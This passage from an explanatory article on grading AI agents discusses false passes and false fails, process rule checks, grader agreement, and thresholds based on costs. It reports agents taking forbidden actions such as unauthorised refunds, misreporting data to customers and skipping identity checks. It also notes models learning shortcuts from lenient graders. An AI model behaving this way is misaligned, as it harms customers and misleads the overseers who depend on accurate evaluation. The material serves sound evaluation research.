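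Some of these faults affect the result as well as the procedure. An agent that quotes the wrong refund has misinformed the customer, even if the database is correct. Misreported data made up 28.4% of Mistral's faults on the airline tasks, and forbidden actions made up 35.1% of GPT-5's. It seems right to deny full credit in such cases. But Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule treats every fault alike, so one unanswered question cancels a success just as a forbidden refund does.

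Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) took a broader approach in *Willful Disobedience*. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to turn an agent's instructions into a list of rules, then has judges search the trajectory for violations. AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of 58 tau2-bench runs (83%) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned a perfect score.

Many of the violations it counts are minor. It found 723 violations across all 140 of Claude's runs, successful or not. In 449 of these violations (62%), the agent sent the customer a message and called a tool in the same turn, which its instructions forbade.

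In one successful run, a customer asked the agent to cancel two duplicate bookings. The agent cancelled the right ones, and the database recorded the refunds. AgentPex lowered the agent's score to 85 out of 100 because the agent had combined messages with tool calls, made remarks such as saying the itinerary "now makes more sense", and had not looked up the bookings again after cancelling them. The second lookup was a step in a plan that AgentPex had generated.

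The rule about messages may have a purpose, such as stopping an agent from announcing a result before the tool confirms it. But if the message is true and the call succeeds, penalising the agent for combining them only enforces a formality. A process check can have much the same flaw as a grader that credits a token gesture, because both score the form of an act instead of its effect.

Counting violations also doesn't show how serious they are. OpenAI's o4-mini never combined a message with a tool call, but it skipped a required identity check seven times, which neither of the other two models did. A developer can separate the two kinds of rule by asking what would happen if the agent broke each one in every run. An agent that never checked identity would eventually let a stranger change someone else's booking, while one that always combined messages with tool calls could still get every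 customer the right booking. The grader should therefore require the identity check for a pass and report violations of the message rule separately.

People also agree less about process than about outcomes. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had at least two people independently judge each of 106 runs on web tasks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.53 to 0.57 for whether the agent achieved the user's goal, but only 0.36 to 0.45 for how well it went about the task.

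Part of the gap comes from turning a continuous process score into pass or fail at a cutoff of 0.8, because similar scores can fall on opposite sides of it. But agreement on process was still lower (0.45 against 0.57) when people judged it directly as yes or no. In this study, "process" meant the quality of the agent's execution, and an agent that did everything right until a login page blocked it earned full marks. People might agree much more on whether an agent broke a clear rule.

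Cao and colleagues report higher figures. They inspected all 131 passing airline runs that their judge had rejected and confirmed 94% to 95% of the rejections. But they started from the judge's findings, which can influence a reviewer. When Rosset's annotators read an automated grader's reasoning, they changed 34 of their outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure. The grader may have pointed out real mistakes, or the annotators may have deferred to it.

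### What each mistake costs

A false fail may lead only to a retry if the grader's mistake was random. But if a script accepts only one way of writing a percentage, an agent that keeps using another valid way will fail every time. A retry can also do harm, because an agent that repeats a refund it has already issued pays the customer twice.

The right level of strictness depends on the costs of the two mistakes. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the agent completed the task. Accepting the work has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_pass, where c_pass is the cost of a false pass. Rejecting it has an expected cost of p × c_fail, where c_fail is the cost of a false fail. Accepting is therefore cheaper when:

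p > c_pass / (c_pass + c_fail)

If a false pass is nine times as bad as a false fail, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5, and if a false fail is nine times as bad as a false pass, it is 0.1.

Rosset and colleagues compared their Universal Verifier with the grader from WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks, on 140 runs that experts had labelled. The last two columns apply the measured error rates to an agent that truly succeeds half the time.

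| Grader | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Chance of success after a pass | Chance of success after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's, with GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 63% | 30% |
| WebVoyager's, with GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 85% | 33% |
| Universal Verifier, with GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 99% | 24% |

In deployment, a false pass on a payment or a medical order might well do nine times as much harm as a false fail. Only the Universal Verifier's passes clear the 0.9 threshold here. Its false-pass rate on the 106 web tasks was 8%, which would put the chance of success after a pass just under 90%. A false pass matters less for a draft email that someone will read before sending, because the reader can easily catch the mistake.

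**In training**, a false fail penalises good work. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task, A and B succeed, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The GRPO formula given earlier then produces these advantages:

| Grading | A (good) | B (good) | C (bad) | D (bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| False fail on B | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
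| False pass on C | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

Each mistake moves the misgraded attempt by 1.58 in the wrong direction, so the two mistakes are equally harmful in this group and the threshold is 0.5. Over many rounds, the model can learn a shortcut from repeated false passes or learn to avoid a valid method from repeated false fails. False fails are especially wasteful on hard tasks. If only one of eight attempts succeeds and the grader fails it, all eight receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group.

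This is a calculation rather than a measured result. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether using graders that agree more closely with official verdicts to guide an agent's self-improvement produces better agents.

In tests for dangerous abilities, a pass means the model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer system. If the grader wrongly fails the model, the developer may underestimate this ability and release the model with too few safeguards. Nobody is likely to rerun the test, because the result is reassuring.

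If a false fail is nine times as harmful as a false pass here, a developer should rule out success only when its probability is below 10%. None of the three graders in the table gets close to that threshold. Even when the Universal Verifier fails a run, there is a 24% chance that the agent succeeded. People should therefore review the failed runs, and the developer should report broken tasks separately instead of counting them as evidence that the agent is incapable.

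The ELT-Bench correction, which raised a score from 22.7% to 32.5%, shows how large the understatement can be, although that benchmark doesn't test dangerous capabilities. If a developer had planned to add safeguards once a model reached 30%, the original score would have led them not to add safeguards that the corrected score called for. False passes still matter in tests of dangerous capabilities, because an inflated score can lead to unnecessary restrictions.

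The rule requires a real probability, but a judge's stated confidence may not be one. In Mohammadi's experiment, an 8-billion-parameter judge wrongly flagged every clean run, yet usually reported a confidence of 0.90.

The probability also changes with the agent. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared 15 automated evaluators of web agents and found that all of them tended to accept failures more often when the agent was more capable. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of its tasks and a judge wrongly fails 10% of those successes. If the judge also passes 10% of the failures, a task it passes has a 93% chance of being a real success. If a new agent succeeds just as often but its failures are more convincing, so that the judge passes 25% of them, that chance drops to 84%, below a threshold of 0.9.

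### Which checks reject the most good work

Checks on recorded effects seem to add few false fails if they accept every correct form of the effect. None of the 24 reviewed failures from WorkArena's record checks was a false fail, although with so few runs the true share could still be about 12%. OSWorld also checks the final state, but it failed eight good runs because its checks didn't allow for other valid solutions.

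Treating equivalent answers as equal removes false failures without necessarily letting in bad work. Zanoli and colleagues asked three engineers to judge 20 of the columns that only the corrected script accepted, without telling them what either script had decided. The majority judged all 20 correct.

Replacing the judge with a stronger model has mixed effects. On the 140 labelled runs, switching the WebVoyager grader from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 cut false passes sharply but nearly doubled false fails. The trade-off was better on the 106 web tasks, where false passes fell from 60% to 28% and false fails rose from 12% to 18%.

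Rubrics written by language models can wrongly fail correct work when they include requirements that nobody stated. Rosset and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to find a live music event and then songs by the artists. An early rubric also required ticket information and links to the event and the songs, so agents that had done the task could fail. A badly designed rubric can also penalize one mistake several times. For example, if an agent misidentifies a neighbourhood and then correctly searches for hotels there, it may lose points for both steps.

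Grading programs that a model writes can be stricter still. Zhang and colleagues had a model write them without seeing a solution. On Terminal-Bench, even with their full method, the programs accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The benchmark's own graders more often erred by accepting wrong work.

The method includes nine short principles, one of which is to make each check as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong. On tau2-bench, the model without these principles wrote more checks and rejected more correct work, and its agreement with the official verdicts fell from a kappa of 0.79 to 0.25. Comparing graders with the official verdicts may be unfair to some strict ones, because it counts them as wrong whenever the official grader is too lenient. Such leniency can't explain the Terminal-Bench result, since reference solutions should pass.

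Before adding a check, a developer can look for false fails by running it on work known to be correct. The single complete submission in the earlier procedure isn't enough, because a check built around the reference solution will usually accept that solution. The submissions need to differ in ways the task allows, such as giving a growth rate as a decimal or a percentage, or fixing a bug in a different part of the program.
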